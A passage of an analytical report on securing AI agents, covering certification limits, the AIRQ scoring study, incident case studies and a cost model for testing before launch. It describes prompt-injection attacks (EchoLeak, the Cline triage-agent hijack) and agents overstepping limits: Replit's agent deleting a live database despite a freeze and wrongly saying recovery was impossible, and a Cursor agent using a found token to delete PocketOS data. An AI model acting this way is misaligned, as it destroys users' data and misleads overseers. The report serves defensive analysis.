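| SOC 2 Type II | Whether controls over security and data worked over 6 to 12 months | The vendor removes former employees' access to customer emails |
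| ISO 27001 | How the company manages information security risks | Someone at the vendor assesses those risks and chooses protections |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company governs its use of AI | The vendor has a process for reviewing the risks of new AI features |

These documents are worth having, because a vendor that lets former employees read customer emails is dangerous however well its agent behaves. But the auditor examines the company and its procedures, and can finish without anyone sending the agent a hostile email. The audit also can't cover an agent that the shop builds afterwards, with its own tools and approval settings. AIUC-1, a newer standard for agents, does include adversarial testing every quarter.

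*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) provides some statistical support for treating certificates and defences separately. The researchers scored 100 agents on five kinds of defence and found almost no correlation between a vendor's certificates and four of the scores. They set aside the fifth, monitoring, because full marks for it depend partly on having a certificate. The result depends on the accuracy of the scores, which come from reading documents.

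### The AIRQ review and its 11%

The same review, known as AIRQ, produced an alarming statistic about agents in 2026, although the reviewers never gave any of the agents a hostile document. The headline of Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) made the statistic sound like a test result. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) went further, claiming in its headline that only 11% "survive a single hostile document".

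AI programs collected public documents about each agent, including vendors' manuals and records of known flaws, and used them to score it. People then reviewed the results the programs flagged and approved the final list. Each agent received a score from 1 to 10 for attack surface (how easily an attacker could compromise it), from 1 to 10 for blast radius (the damage it could do once compromised), and from 0 to 15 for its defences.

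The 11% are agents with an attack surface of at least 5 and at least 7 points for defence. Another 33% also had at least 7 points for defence but a smaller attack surface. By the review's own standard, then, 44% of the agents had adequate defences, four times the share in the headlines. HubSpot Breeze, for example, has 8 points for defence but is wrongly counted as a failure in the headlines because its attack surface is 4.8, just below the cutoff of 5.

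The hostile document comes from another part of the review, where Neelou and colleagues found that nearly all the agents could read text from outsiders, see private data and send information out. The software developer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three abilities could in principle follow instructions hidden in a document and send the data to a thief. That is a good reason to worry about an agent's design, but the researchers didn't account for any defences the agents had, so this finding can't show how many attacks would succeed.

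The defence scores also depend heavily on what vendors disclose. Each kind of defence can earn three points if outsiders can verify it, at most two if only the vendor has documented it, and none without evidence. A low score may therefore mean that the defences are weak or that the vendor keeps them private, and "None found" in the Index is ambiguous in the same way. Neelou and colleagues say that 83% of claimed defences "rest on no public evidence", but that figure must include defences that vendors have described publicly and nobody else has verified, because it is a share of the points awarded and a defence with no evidence earns no points.

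The overall score has a stranger problem. With *A* for attack surface, *B* for blast radius and *D* for defence, the formula is

*B* × (*A* × *D* / 7 + 5) / (*A* + 5)

and a higher result is better. Breeze has a blast radius of 3.75, so its score is 3.75 × (4.8 × 8 / 7 + 5) / 9.8, or 4.01. (Its profile also gives the score as 2.93, apparently by mistake.) If Breeze could do twice as much damage with the same defences, its score would double to 8.02, and it would move from the "medium risk" band to "minimal risk". The formula rewards capability that comes with strong defences, which may suit a company choosing between powerful agents. An underwriter estimating a possible loss should look at blast radius separately.

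Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026), which announced the review, calls it independent. But Adversa AI led the work, and as a security company it benefits when buyers worry about agents. It published its formulas and scoring rules, so readers can find these problems. The individual profiles can still help buyers decide what to ask a vendor, but the 11% shouldn't be used as a pass rate.

### Whether disclosure improved in 2026

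Nobody appears to have repeated the Index's count since the end of 2025, so there is no reliable figure for how it has changed. AIRQ's scores can't provide one because they cover different agents and use a different method. Model developers had earlier become less open on average, according to the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, cited in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research.

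Vendors published new documents in 2026, some of them about particular agents. Okta's *Auth0 Security AI Agent Model Card* (2026), published in June, covers one agent, but it says that safeguards vary by product and "may include" measures such as filtering inputs and blocking certain terms, so a customer can't tell from it whether this agent has any of them. DataRobot's *AI Policy* (2026), from October, links to the model developers' own safety documents, which can't show how an agent built on DataRobot's platform behaves with a customer's tools.

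Industry and government bodies also published more about agent security. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) sets out ways to protect agents but doesn't report how particular products performed. Singapore's AI safety institute worked with its South Korean counterpart to evaluate whether agents leak sensitive data, and recommends testing capability and safety separately (Singapore AISI, 2026). For instance, the refund agent could pay the right amount but send the customer someone else's address with the confirmation.

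Some proposals for what vendors should disclose are now fairly specific. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners asked for "agent cards", similar to nutrition labels, that would list an agent's tools, its level of autonomy and evidence that it has no more access than it needs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a profile with minimum scores that an agent must reach regardless of its overall performance. The profile would expire after a material change to the agent, so a vendor couldn't rely on an old test after switching models.

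OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends that testers state which parts of the agent they attacked, how thoroughly, and with how many test inputs, and that they list the threats they didn't test. For Breeze, these details would tell a buyer whether PacketLabs had tried prompt injection and, if so, on which agents.

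## What the incidents show

Companies that publish little about their testing sometimes explain a failure in detail. Accounts of six failures from 2025 and 2026 come from companies involved, customers or journalists with internal documents. Tighter permissions would probably have prevented four of the failures, and a standard adversarial test would probably have caught two, including one of those four. Little is known about what anyone tested before launch in all six cases, so they are a poor guide to how far testing reduces the risk.

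### How to read an incident report

A buyer or underwriter can get most of the value from an incident report by answering five questions:

1. What could the agent do? The answer should include any permissions that nobody meant to give it.
2. What had anyone tested before launch? If nobody has disclosed this, the answer is "unknown".
3. What failed? It could be the model, a written instruction, an access setting or a person who relied on the agent.
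4. What did it cost? Early reports often mistake a temporary loss for a permanent one.
5. Would a reasonable test before launch have exposed the fault?

Answers to the last question are prone to hindsight bias, because almost any fault looks easy to find once someone has described it. A fair standard is a test that a careful company could have run in about a week, using attacks known at the time and giving the agent the tools and permissions it had in production.

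The kitchen equipment shop's refund agent could fail in three ways. The white-text email could get it to empty the account, a fault that a standard adversarial test would have caught. The agent could delete the shop's order history because its login happened to allow that, and a narrower login would have prevented the loss without any test. Or the agent could start misreading dates after the developer updates the model six months after launch, a problem that no plausible test before launch would have found.

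### EchoLeak and Cline: known kinds of attack

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's emails and documents. In January 2025 the company Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw, later named EchoLeak, that let an outsider obtain private data by planting instructions in text Copilot would read. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft classified the flaw as critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft also said that nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

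Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. This is the best evidence that a test would have caught it. But Microsoft had been selling Copilot to businesses since late 2023, and some of those dozen cases may have come to light after that. A test repeated in 2024 would therefore have had a better chance of catching EchoLeak than one before launch. It is unknown whether Microsoft ran either test. It may have tested for the simpler attack and missed the extended variant.

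The evidence is stronger for Cline, a company that makes a coding agent. Cline used a second agent to sort problem reports filed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone with a GitHub account could start this agent by filing a report, and it had permission to run commands and edit files, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that a malicious report could take control of the agent through prompt injection and open a path to Cline's software releases. He confirmed the prompt injection on a copy of Cline's code, a test Cline could have run itself, according to his post in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes the attack as a combination of "well-understood vulnerabilities".

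Cline also had a warning. The timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* shows that Khan's last email, sent on 7 February 2026, went unanswered. He published his findings two days later, and Cline fixed the fault within about 30 minutes. But a stolen credential still worked, and on 17 February someone used it to publish an altered version of Cline. Cline had already removed the faulty agent, so the thief had probably taken the credential before then.

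For about eight hours, anyone who installed or updated Cline's command-line tool also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) describes OpenClaw as a legitimate open source project and concludes that "no malicious code was delivered". That is generous, because the agent had full access to the computer and was installed without the owner's consent. But the headline of LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) probably overstates the number of machines, because 4,000 is the number of downloads, and one machine can download a program several times.

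Tighter permissions would have worked here too, because an agent that sorts problem reports needs to read and label them but not run commands.

### Replit, Amazon and PocketOS: too much access

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software companies, was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent could still make them.

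Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". The company started separating development databases from production databases automatically, and Masad promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. If the databases had already been separated, the agent could not have reached the live data, even if it ignored its instructions. It is unknown what Replit had tested. A tester could have declared a freeze and then given the agent a reason to break it, but if the agent broke freezes only occasionally, a few passed tests would have proved little.

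Lemkin recovered the data by hand, although the agent had told him this wouldn't work. The agent also apologized and claimed to have panicked. Press coverage often quotes such confessions, but they are poor evidence of why an agent failed, because a language model asked to explain an action will write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the cause.

The cause of Amazon's incident is disputed. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers used. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the system, interrupting the service for 13 hours in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter said that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it and that its changes didn't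 need a second person's approval, although such changes normally do.

Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and user error, "not AI". It said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production.

The two accounts are closer than they appear, because both describe an agent with more access than it should have had, and Amazon's remedy fits either one. Amazon reasonably argues that the same setting could have let a person or an ordinary program do the damage, although an engineer might have hesitated before deleting a whole system to fix part of it. It is not known what Amazon had tested. The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon agent. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected its cloud business "entirely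 false", and too few facts are agreed to classify it.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, describes the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate system for trying out changes. It ran into a login problem, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete live data at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to delete recent backups too. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of them.

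PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping its customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. Railway then recovered the missing data, and Tom's Hardware quotes Crane's 27 April announcement of the recovery. The lasting harm was therefore the outage and the manual work. Someone who read only Crane's first post would have thought three months of records were lost.

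Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete a database. He wrote that Railway offered no narrower kind. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process didn't make the right choice obvious. Either way, the token could do far more than the job required. Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours so that customers can undo them, whether an agent or a person made the mistake.

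This is the only one of the six cases with any public hint of earlier testing. Railway's chief executive answered Crane with "We have evals for this", meaning tests of how an AI system behaves. Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own agent, but another company's agent made the deletion, through an older connection that lacked the usual safeguards. Railway's tests may have been good without covering that case. An adversarial test by PocketOS would probably have missed the fault too, unless the testers happened to copy the forgotten token into their test system. A search for stored tokens would have been easier and more likely to work.

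A more recent case of the same kind may be the reported loss of the final cut of a Swedish reality competition, which Landymore (2026) describes in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the agent had access to the production server. Some similar losses have turned out to be smaller than first reported, so it is too early to estimate the cost.

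### Meta: bad advice that a colleague followed

In March 2026 The Information reported on a security incident at Meta, based on internal messages and an incident report. An engineer had used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval, and the colleague followed its advice. For almost two hours, engineers could see company and user data they had no permission to see.

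Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) reports that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and that other security issues contributed to it. Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled". How Meta had tested the agent is unknown.

A test could have shown that the agent posted without asking, and an approval step could have stopped the post. But the engineer might have approved the bad advice, and the colleague would still have followed it. To predict the harm, testers would have needed to find this wrong answer, guess that someone would act on it, and know about the other weaknesses. Of the six cases, this one comes closest to being one that no plausible test would have found. A check on changes to data access, whoever suggested them, would have protected better.

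| Case | Testing before launch | Known cost | Would a standard adversarial test have caught it? | Would tighter permissions have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Unknown | No known theft | Probably | Only by limiting what Copilot could read or send |
| Cline | Unknown | About 4,000 downloads of an altered release | Yes | Yes |
| Replit | Unknown | Data recovered; refund promised | Perhaps | Yes |
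| Amazon | Unknown | One service interrupted, reportedly for 13 hours | Perhaps | Yes |
| PocketOS | Host had some tests; coverage unclear | Data recovered within three days; heavy manual work | Unlikely | Yes |
| Meta | Unknown | Data exposed for almost two hours; no known misuse | Only in part | Only in part |

Public cases probably include too many deletions, which permissions prevent well, and too few leaks, which adversarial tests are good at finding. Customers notice when a database disappears, but a company may never find out that its agent has leaked an address list. This table is therefore not good evidence that permissions matter twice as much as tests.

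Somebody also has to check the permissions. Crane didn't know what his token could do, and Amazon told the Financial Times that its engineer had "broader permissions than expected". A buyer could ask a vendor to list everything the agent's login can access and to show how long the customer has to undo a deletion.

### Surveys of incident rates

Many companies appear to be in Crane's position. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. While 94% were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 33% said that new agents received just the access their task required. At least 61% were therefore confident without having taken that step.

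Cequence, which paid for the survey and sells security for AI agents, announced that the remaining two-thirds "run on broad standing permissions". SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 46% of respondents did so. About 11% gave an agent all the permissions of the person who deployed it, and about 9% had no consistent process. None of these is good practice, but Cequence overstated how common broad standing permissions are.

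In total, 65% of respondents reported an agent acting outside its intended scope or authorised access. TechInformed explains that this combines 29% who reported measurable impact with 36% who reported a near miss. EMA didn't break the impact down by severity, so the 29% could include anything from a brief disruption to a serious leak. SecureWorld reads the 29% and 36% as shares of the 65%, which would mean only 19% of organisations had measurable impact. That can't be right, because the two figures add up to 65%, not 100%.

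The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security, received 445 responses to a survey in September and November 2025. Its *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations "have had AI agents exceed their intended permissions" and 47% had a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Its *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) uses milder wording, reporting that agents at those 53% of organisations exceed their permissions "occasionally or sometimes".

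Zenity, which sells security for agents, paid for this survey and helped write the questions. Its chief executive said that such violations were "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". He seems to have counted as routine every respondent except the 8% who answered that agents never exceed their permissions. The violations can also be minor. One example in Zenity (2026) is an agent that was supposed to research suppliers but sent one of them a request for a quote. Another, a support agent that changes records it should only read, is more worrying.

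Incident rates can differ widely even between surveys by the same organisation. In a second survey, in January 2026, 65% of 418 respondents reported an agent-related incident in the past year, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). The organisation wrote the questions with Token Security, which also sells agent security. The result is 18 points above the first survey's 47%, while random sampling would explain a difference of only about 6 or 7 points. Agents may have become more common between the surveys, but they were only two months apart, so different questions or respondents probably account for much of the gap.

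The second survey also found no respondent whose incidents had "zero material business impact". This is hard to reconcile with EMA's results, in which near misses outnumbered harmful incidents. If the Cloud Security Alliance had counted only harmful incidents, its rate should have been lower than in a survey with a looser definition. Perhaps the form gave people no way to report a harmless incident.

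Gravitee's 88% includes suspected incidents, which raises the total further. If 30 of 100 firms had confirmed an incident and another 40 suspected one, the headline figure would be 70%, even if all 40 suspicions were false. Surveys can also miss incidents. In EMA's survey, 46% of respondents could not easily produce a complete record of what a particular agent had done in the past 30 days, so some of them would not know whether it had exceeded its permissions.

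Even an accurate figure for companies would say little about the risk from one agent. Nearly 40% of the organisations in EMA's survey ran more than 20 agents. If a company has 20 agents, and each has a 5% chance of acting out of scope at some point, the chance of at least one such event is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

This assumes that the agents fail independently. An underwriter who read EMA's 65% as the risk for a single agent would overestimate that risk by a factor of about 13 in this example.

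### What incident records cannot show

The AI Incident Database and the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, can't supply the rate of incidents per agent because their entries have no field for how many similar agents were in use. They also have no field for what anyone had tested beforehand. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*, about Meta, is based on one article from The Verge, which drew on The Information. The entry treats the incident as an allegation, although Meta had confirmed it.

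The OECD labels the summaries in its monitor as AI-generated and warns readers not to take them as its official view. The warning is justified, because three of the summaries contain errors or omissions. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) lists "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. It also classifies the agent's task as content generation and chatbots, so a researcher who searched that field for agents that change live systems would miss one of the best-known cases. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports "significant data loss" but not the recovery. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) attributes OpenClaw to Meta, but Meta's agent was only similar to OpenClaw.

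Cleaner records would still give only the number of failures. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That count includes only cases that came to light, and nobody knows how many didn't. Dividing it by Gravitee's estimate of three million agents in large American and British firms gives about one case for every 16,000 agents, which could make agents look safer than they are.

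To estimate how much testing helps, a researcher would also need to know how many of the agents in use had been through a test. Suppose a database held 100 incidents, 80 involving untested agents and 20 involving tested ones, and that 10,000 agents were in use. The same 100 incidents would support opposite conclusions, depending on how many of the 10,000 were tested:

| Untested agents | Tested agents | Incidents per 1,000 untested agents | Incidents per 1,000 tested agents |
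|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 16 | 4 |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 9,500 | 500 | 8 | 40 |

Tested agents failed a quarter as often as the others if half of all agents were tested, but almost five times as often if only 500 were. Even then, the tests could still be useful, because companies probably test their most powerful agents first, and those can do the most damage. A fair comparison would follow agents with similar tools and permissions, some tested before launch and some not, and count the failures in both groups. It would also count the faults that testers fixed before launch, since those never become incidents.

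## Why companies launch first

When a company delays a launch to test an agent, everyone involved can see what the company loses by waiting, but nobody sees the failure that testing prevents. This difference probably explains some of the rush to launch, but companies also have practical reasons, some of them good. In many ordinary cases, a company would lose money by testing first even if it paid for all the harm its agent did.

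### Gains that start at launch

The kitchen equipment shop saves no money during the weeks it spends testing the refund agent, because it still has to pay four employees to read emails.

Companies seem surer of these gains than their own measurements justify. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on a survey of 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators. AI had increased profits for 40% of respondents and made no difference for 43%. Among the financial firms, 55% found it difficult to measure AI's value, as did 76% of the large ones. The survey covered all kinds of AI, so the results for agents could be better or worse.

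At an event described by techUK (2026), a trade body for technology companies, panellists said that agents had helped them reduce fraud by a third. Call times at one bank's fraud centre had reportedly fallen to a third of their previous length. The panellists had an interest in the technology, and the account doesn't explain how these figures were measured, but a manager who believes even half of the reported improvement will want to launch quickly.

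Governments add to the pressure. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) urges the sector to move "beyond isolated pilots to rapidly scaled AI". There is good evidence that companies expect gains and that others encourage them to, but weaker evidence that companies achieve those gains. Managers who overestimate the gains will also overestimate how much they lose by waiting.

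### Losses that fall on others

The company that launches an agent pays for some of the resulting harm through refunds, overtime and lost customers, but rarely for all of it. When PocketOS lost its database, the people who suffered included drivers who had come to collect a car. Meta's incident exposed its users' data. A company with $2 million can't pay for a $10 million loss even if a court orders it to.

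How large a share companies bear is unknown, but some evidence shows what they think they should bear. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed the main responsibility for AI on the regulated financial firm, but only 18% of financial firms and 16% of vendors agreed. Firms and vendors most often preferred to decide case by case. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining how banks assign liability for AI agents and whether they do so fairly.

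When a firm prefers to decide case by case who bears a loss, a manager planning a launch can't easily work out how much the company would have to pay. That uncertainty makes the potential loss easier to ignore. The preference doesn't prove that the firm expects to avoid paying.

### Staff who cannot stop a launch, and agents they never see

A security specialist can find a serious fault and still have no power to delay the launch. A British business, for example, adopted new software despite an employee's warning about its login protection. Most of the AI product companies in Lu and colleagues' survey left testing to developers, so the same people were looking for faults and trying to finish the product.

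This evidence is mostly indirect. It shows that some warnings go unheeded and that often nobody independent is responsible for testing, but not how often someone with a good reason to stop a launch lacks the authority to do so. Okta's finding that security concerns often slow adoption suggests that security staff have some influence, though slowing a project is easier than vetoing it.

Even a security department with a veto can block only the launches it knows about. Building an agent from a template may feel to an employee like setting up a spreadsheet, which nobody would send for a security review. The Cambridge researchers suggest that agents and generative AI have spread quickly partly because they take less engineering than older kinds of machine learning. Of the financial firms they surveyed, 53% spent under $100,000 a year on AI.

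Banks, which have more practice than most companies at keeping track of such systems, have the same problem. After a roundtable with senior risk managers from ten banks and building societies, the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) reported that early experiments with AI had exposed gaps in how firms listed, monitored and validated their models. In the Cloud Security Alliance's second survey, 82% of enterprises had AI agents that they hadn't known about. It is fairly well established that companies lose track of their agents, but it is less clear how many of the missing agents come from employees using templates.

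### Scarce testers and results that go stale

Adversarial testing requires people who understand both language models and the business, and they are hard to find. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), which describes three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025, lists a shortage of AI skills as one likely reason for slow deployment.

Buyers often rely on the vendor instead. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed financial firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) summarised the results from a Financial Times report. Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about security. The exact figures are uncertain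 because only about 100 firms completed the whole survey and all of them reported on themselves, but firms have little reason to understate how well they understand their systems.

A test result also loses value when the agent changes. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, points out that bank regulators wrote their older rules for fairly static models with stable settings and decisions that a reviewer could reconstruct afterwards. An agent's developer may replace the underlying model several times a year, and most companies in Lu and colleagues' survey doubted that they could judge the effect of such an update. A manager might reasonably hesitate to spend a month testing an agent that will change within months. Frequent changes are a good reason to choose quick tests that the company can repeat, rather than to skip testing altogether.

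### Human review as a substitute

*Measuring Agents in Production* found that human checks were the usual method, and a company that has them may think it has dealt with the risk. Managers can also feel safe without taking the relevant precaution, as many in EMA's survey did about their agents' access.

Careful review is expensive. If an employee at the shop spends two minutes on each of 300 refunds, the reviews take ten hours a day, which is more than one full-time job. The shop set out to replace four jobs, so it loses a good part of its saving. It can recover that saving only by having the employee review faster and catch fewer mistakes.

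The Cambridge researchers describe the same problem in software engineering, where AI produces so much code so quickly that manual review is becoming less effective. Panellists at techUK's event called human oversight at the scale of agents "structurally impossible yet critical". Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, adds that an agent's unexpected actions may be hard to spot as they happen, and that the problems can compound while the agent keeps working. Some regulators share these doubts. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives from the Bank of England and the international Financial Stability Board considered it more important to keep someone accountable overall than to keep a human in the loop.

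Most of this is expert opinion rather than measurement, but the arithmetic of reviewing hundreds of decisions a day supports it. Human review is still a sensible safeguard for an agent that makes a few slow, important decisions.

### A simple rule for testing first

Several of these causes can go into one calculation. As an illustration, suppose a company is choosing between testing an agent before launch and never testing it. Testing first is the better choice when

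*p* × *d* × *s* × *L* > *g* × *t* + *c*

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance of a serious failure in a year of use | 5% |
| *d* | Share of such failures the test would catch, so that the company can fix the cause | 60% |
| *s* | Share of the loss the company bears | 30% or 100% |
| *L* | Total loss from a serious failure | $10 million |
| *g* | Gain from each week the agent runs, after any losses that no test would prevent | $50,000 |
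| *t* | Weeks by which testing delays the launch | 4 |
| *c* | Cost of the test | $60,000 |

The numbers are invented. They would suit a retailer much larger than the kitchen shop, one whose agent does the work of about 50 employees at $1,000 a week each.

Waiting four weeks costs this retailer $200,000 in lost gains, and the test costs another $60,000, for a total of $260,000. The test prevents an expected loss of 5% × 60% × $10 million, or $300,000, over the year. If the retailer bears all of that loss, testing first leaves it $40,000 better off. If it bears only 30%, the test saves it just $90,000, so it will skip the test, even though testing would spare customers and others an expected loss of $210,000. The retailer breaks even when it bears about 87% of the loss.

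A shortage of testers raises *c* and *t*. A manager who trusts human review will put *p* close to zero. Test results can also go stale. If the developer replaces the model after six months and the old results no longer hold, the test prevents only $150,000 of expected loss, and even a retailer that bore all of that loss wouldn't wait for the test. The rule can't account for companies where security staff lack authority or for agents built by employees, because nobody with authority makes the comparison.

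The value of *t* is easy to misjudge because it includes only the weeks that testing adds to the schedule. If testers work while lawyers are still negotiating the vendor's contract, a four-week test may delay the launch by one week or not at all.

### The case for launching first

A third choice is to launch immediately and test during the first four weeks. The company still pays $60,000 for the test but doesn't give up $200,000 in gains. However, it runs the agent for those four weeks with faults that testing first would have found. If the risk is the same every week, the expected loss from those faults is $300,000 × 4/52, or about $23,000. A retailer that bears the whole loss is therefore about $177,000 better off launching first.

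| Retailer's expected result over a year, compared with never testing | It bears 30% of losses | It bears all losses |
|---|---|---|
| Test first, then launch | $170,000 worse | $40,000 better |
| Launch, then test in the first four weeks | $23,000 better | $217,000 better |

The retailer makes the same choice in both columns. If it had to pay for less than about 22% of the harm, it wouldn't test at all. Paying for a larger share raises the value of testing, but even paying for all of the harm doesn't make the retailer test before launch.

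The length of the test hardly matters to this result, because a longer test increases both the gains the retailer gives up and the losses it avoids. The retailer can compare one week's gain, $50,000, with one week's preventable loss, about $5,800. When the risk is even, waiting pays only if the preventable loss is larger than the gain, and an agent with losses that large would lose money every week it ran untested.

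A company can reason this way without putting profit ahead of other people's safety. The right-hand column includes all the losses, whoever suffers them, and launching first still does better. Customers may benefit from an early launch too. If an agent cuts a bank's fraud by a third, four weeks of testing mean four more weeks of fraud at the old rate. Some faults appear only in live use, and an early launch also lets the company find those sooner.

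The calculation assumes that the $50,000 is a real saving. If the retailer gains it by taking customers from a rival that is still testing its own agent, the public gains much less, and so loses less from waiting than the retailer does.

### Limits of that case

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the risk is spread evenly over the year. Testing first is the better choice if more than two-thirds of the year's risk falls in the first four weeks, because the retailer then avoids more than $200,000 of expected loss by waiting. It is also better if the risk is even but a serious failure costs more than about $87 million. The retailer would break even with smaller changes to both assumptions, such as a $20 million loss with a third of the risk in the first four weeks.

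Some failures probably cluster at launch. A login with too much access exists from the first day, and attackers may try a new agent before its owner has learned what normal use looks like. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports that British regulators see AI shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack that uses it. In Cline's case, someone published an altered release eight days after Khan publicly described the weakness. But Microsoft had been selling Copilot for more than a year when Aim Security reported EchoLeak. Two-thirds of the risk in one month seems too high for most agents, though believable for an agent that can move money and takes requests from anyone.

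Irreversible harm is harder to include in the calculation. A large enough *L* covers it in principle, but a company is likely to count only what it would have to pay, such as the cost of notifying customers whose addresses have leaked. Someone whose address has reached a violent former partner can't make it secret again. Averages are also more meaningful for a company with a hundred agents than for the victim of one failure. A manager shouldn't value four weeks of exposure at $23,000 if the agent could do this kind of harm.

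Companies may also postpone the test and never run it, because the staff who would have done it have moved to the next launch and a month without trouble makes the agent look safe. Such a month is very weak evidence of safety. An agent with a 5% yearly chance of serious failure has a 99.6% chance of getting through its first four weeks without one, and an agent with a 50% yearly chance has about a 95% chance.

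The risk that a postponed test never happens doesn't change the retailer's decision to launch first. Even if it bears all losses, testing first is the better choice only if it expects more than four out of five postponed tests never to happen. The consequences for outsiders are much larger. If the retailer bears 30% of losses, others face about $16,000 of preventable expected loss when it tests in the first month, and $210,000 a year when it never tests. A regulator therefore has more reason than the company to insist on a date for the test.

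In a staged rollout, the company launches with tight limits and relaxes them after the test. Suppose the limits halve the retailer's weekly gain but cut the largest possible loss to a tenth. If an unrestricted agent could cause a $10 million loss, the retailer still does better by launching without limits. If an unrestricted agent could cause a loss of between roughly $50 million and $430 million, a limited launch is better than either an unrestricted launch or waiting. Above roughly $430 million, the retailer should wait. Many of the companies in *Measuring Agents in Production* were already launching with similar limits, and banks are now doing the same.

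### Whether bank rules cover agents

Regulators have long expected banks to check models before using them. A bank might use a model to decide who gets a mortgage or how much money to hold against bad debts, and if the model is wrong, the bank can lose a great deal before anyone notices. Regulators call this model risk. Under the American guidance of 2011, people independent of a model's developers were supposed to validate it, which meant checking that it was sound and suited to its purpose. The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough knowledge and standing to get the model changed. Few security specialists in other industries have this kind of support from a regulator.

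In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The new version excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

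Despite the exclusion, supervisors can still object when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law, according to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026). *SR 26-2 lands*, by the vendor Roval AI, notes that the agencies tell banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for whatever the guidance omits. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left agents out because the technology was changing too fast for fixed rules. It also describes a shift in emphasis from the danger of using bad models to the danger of not using models.

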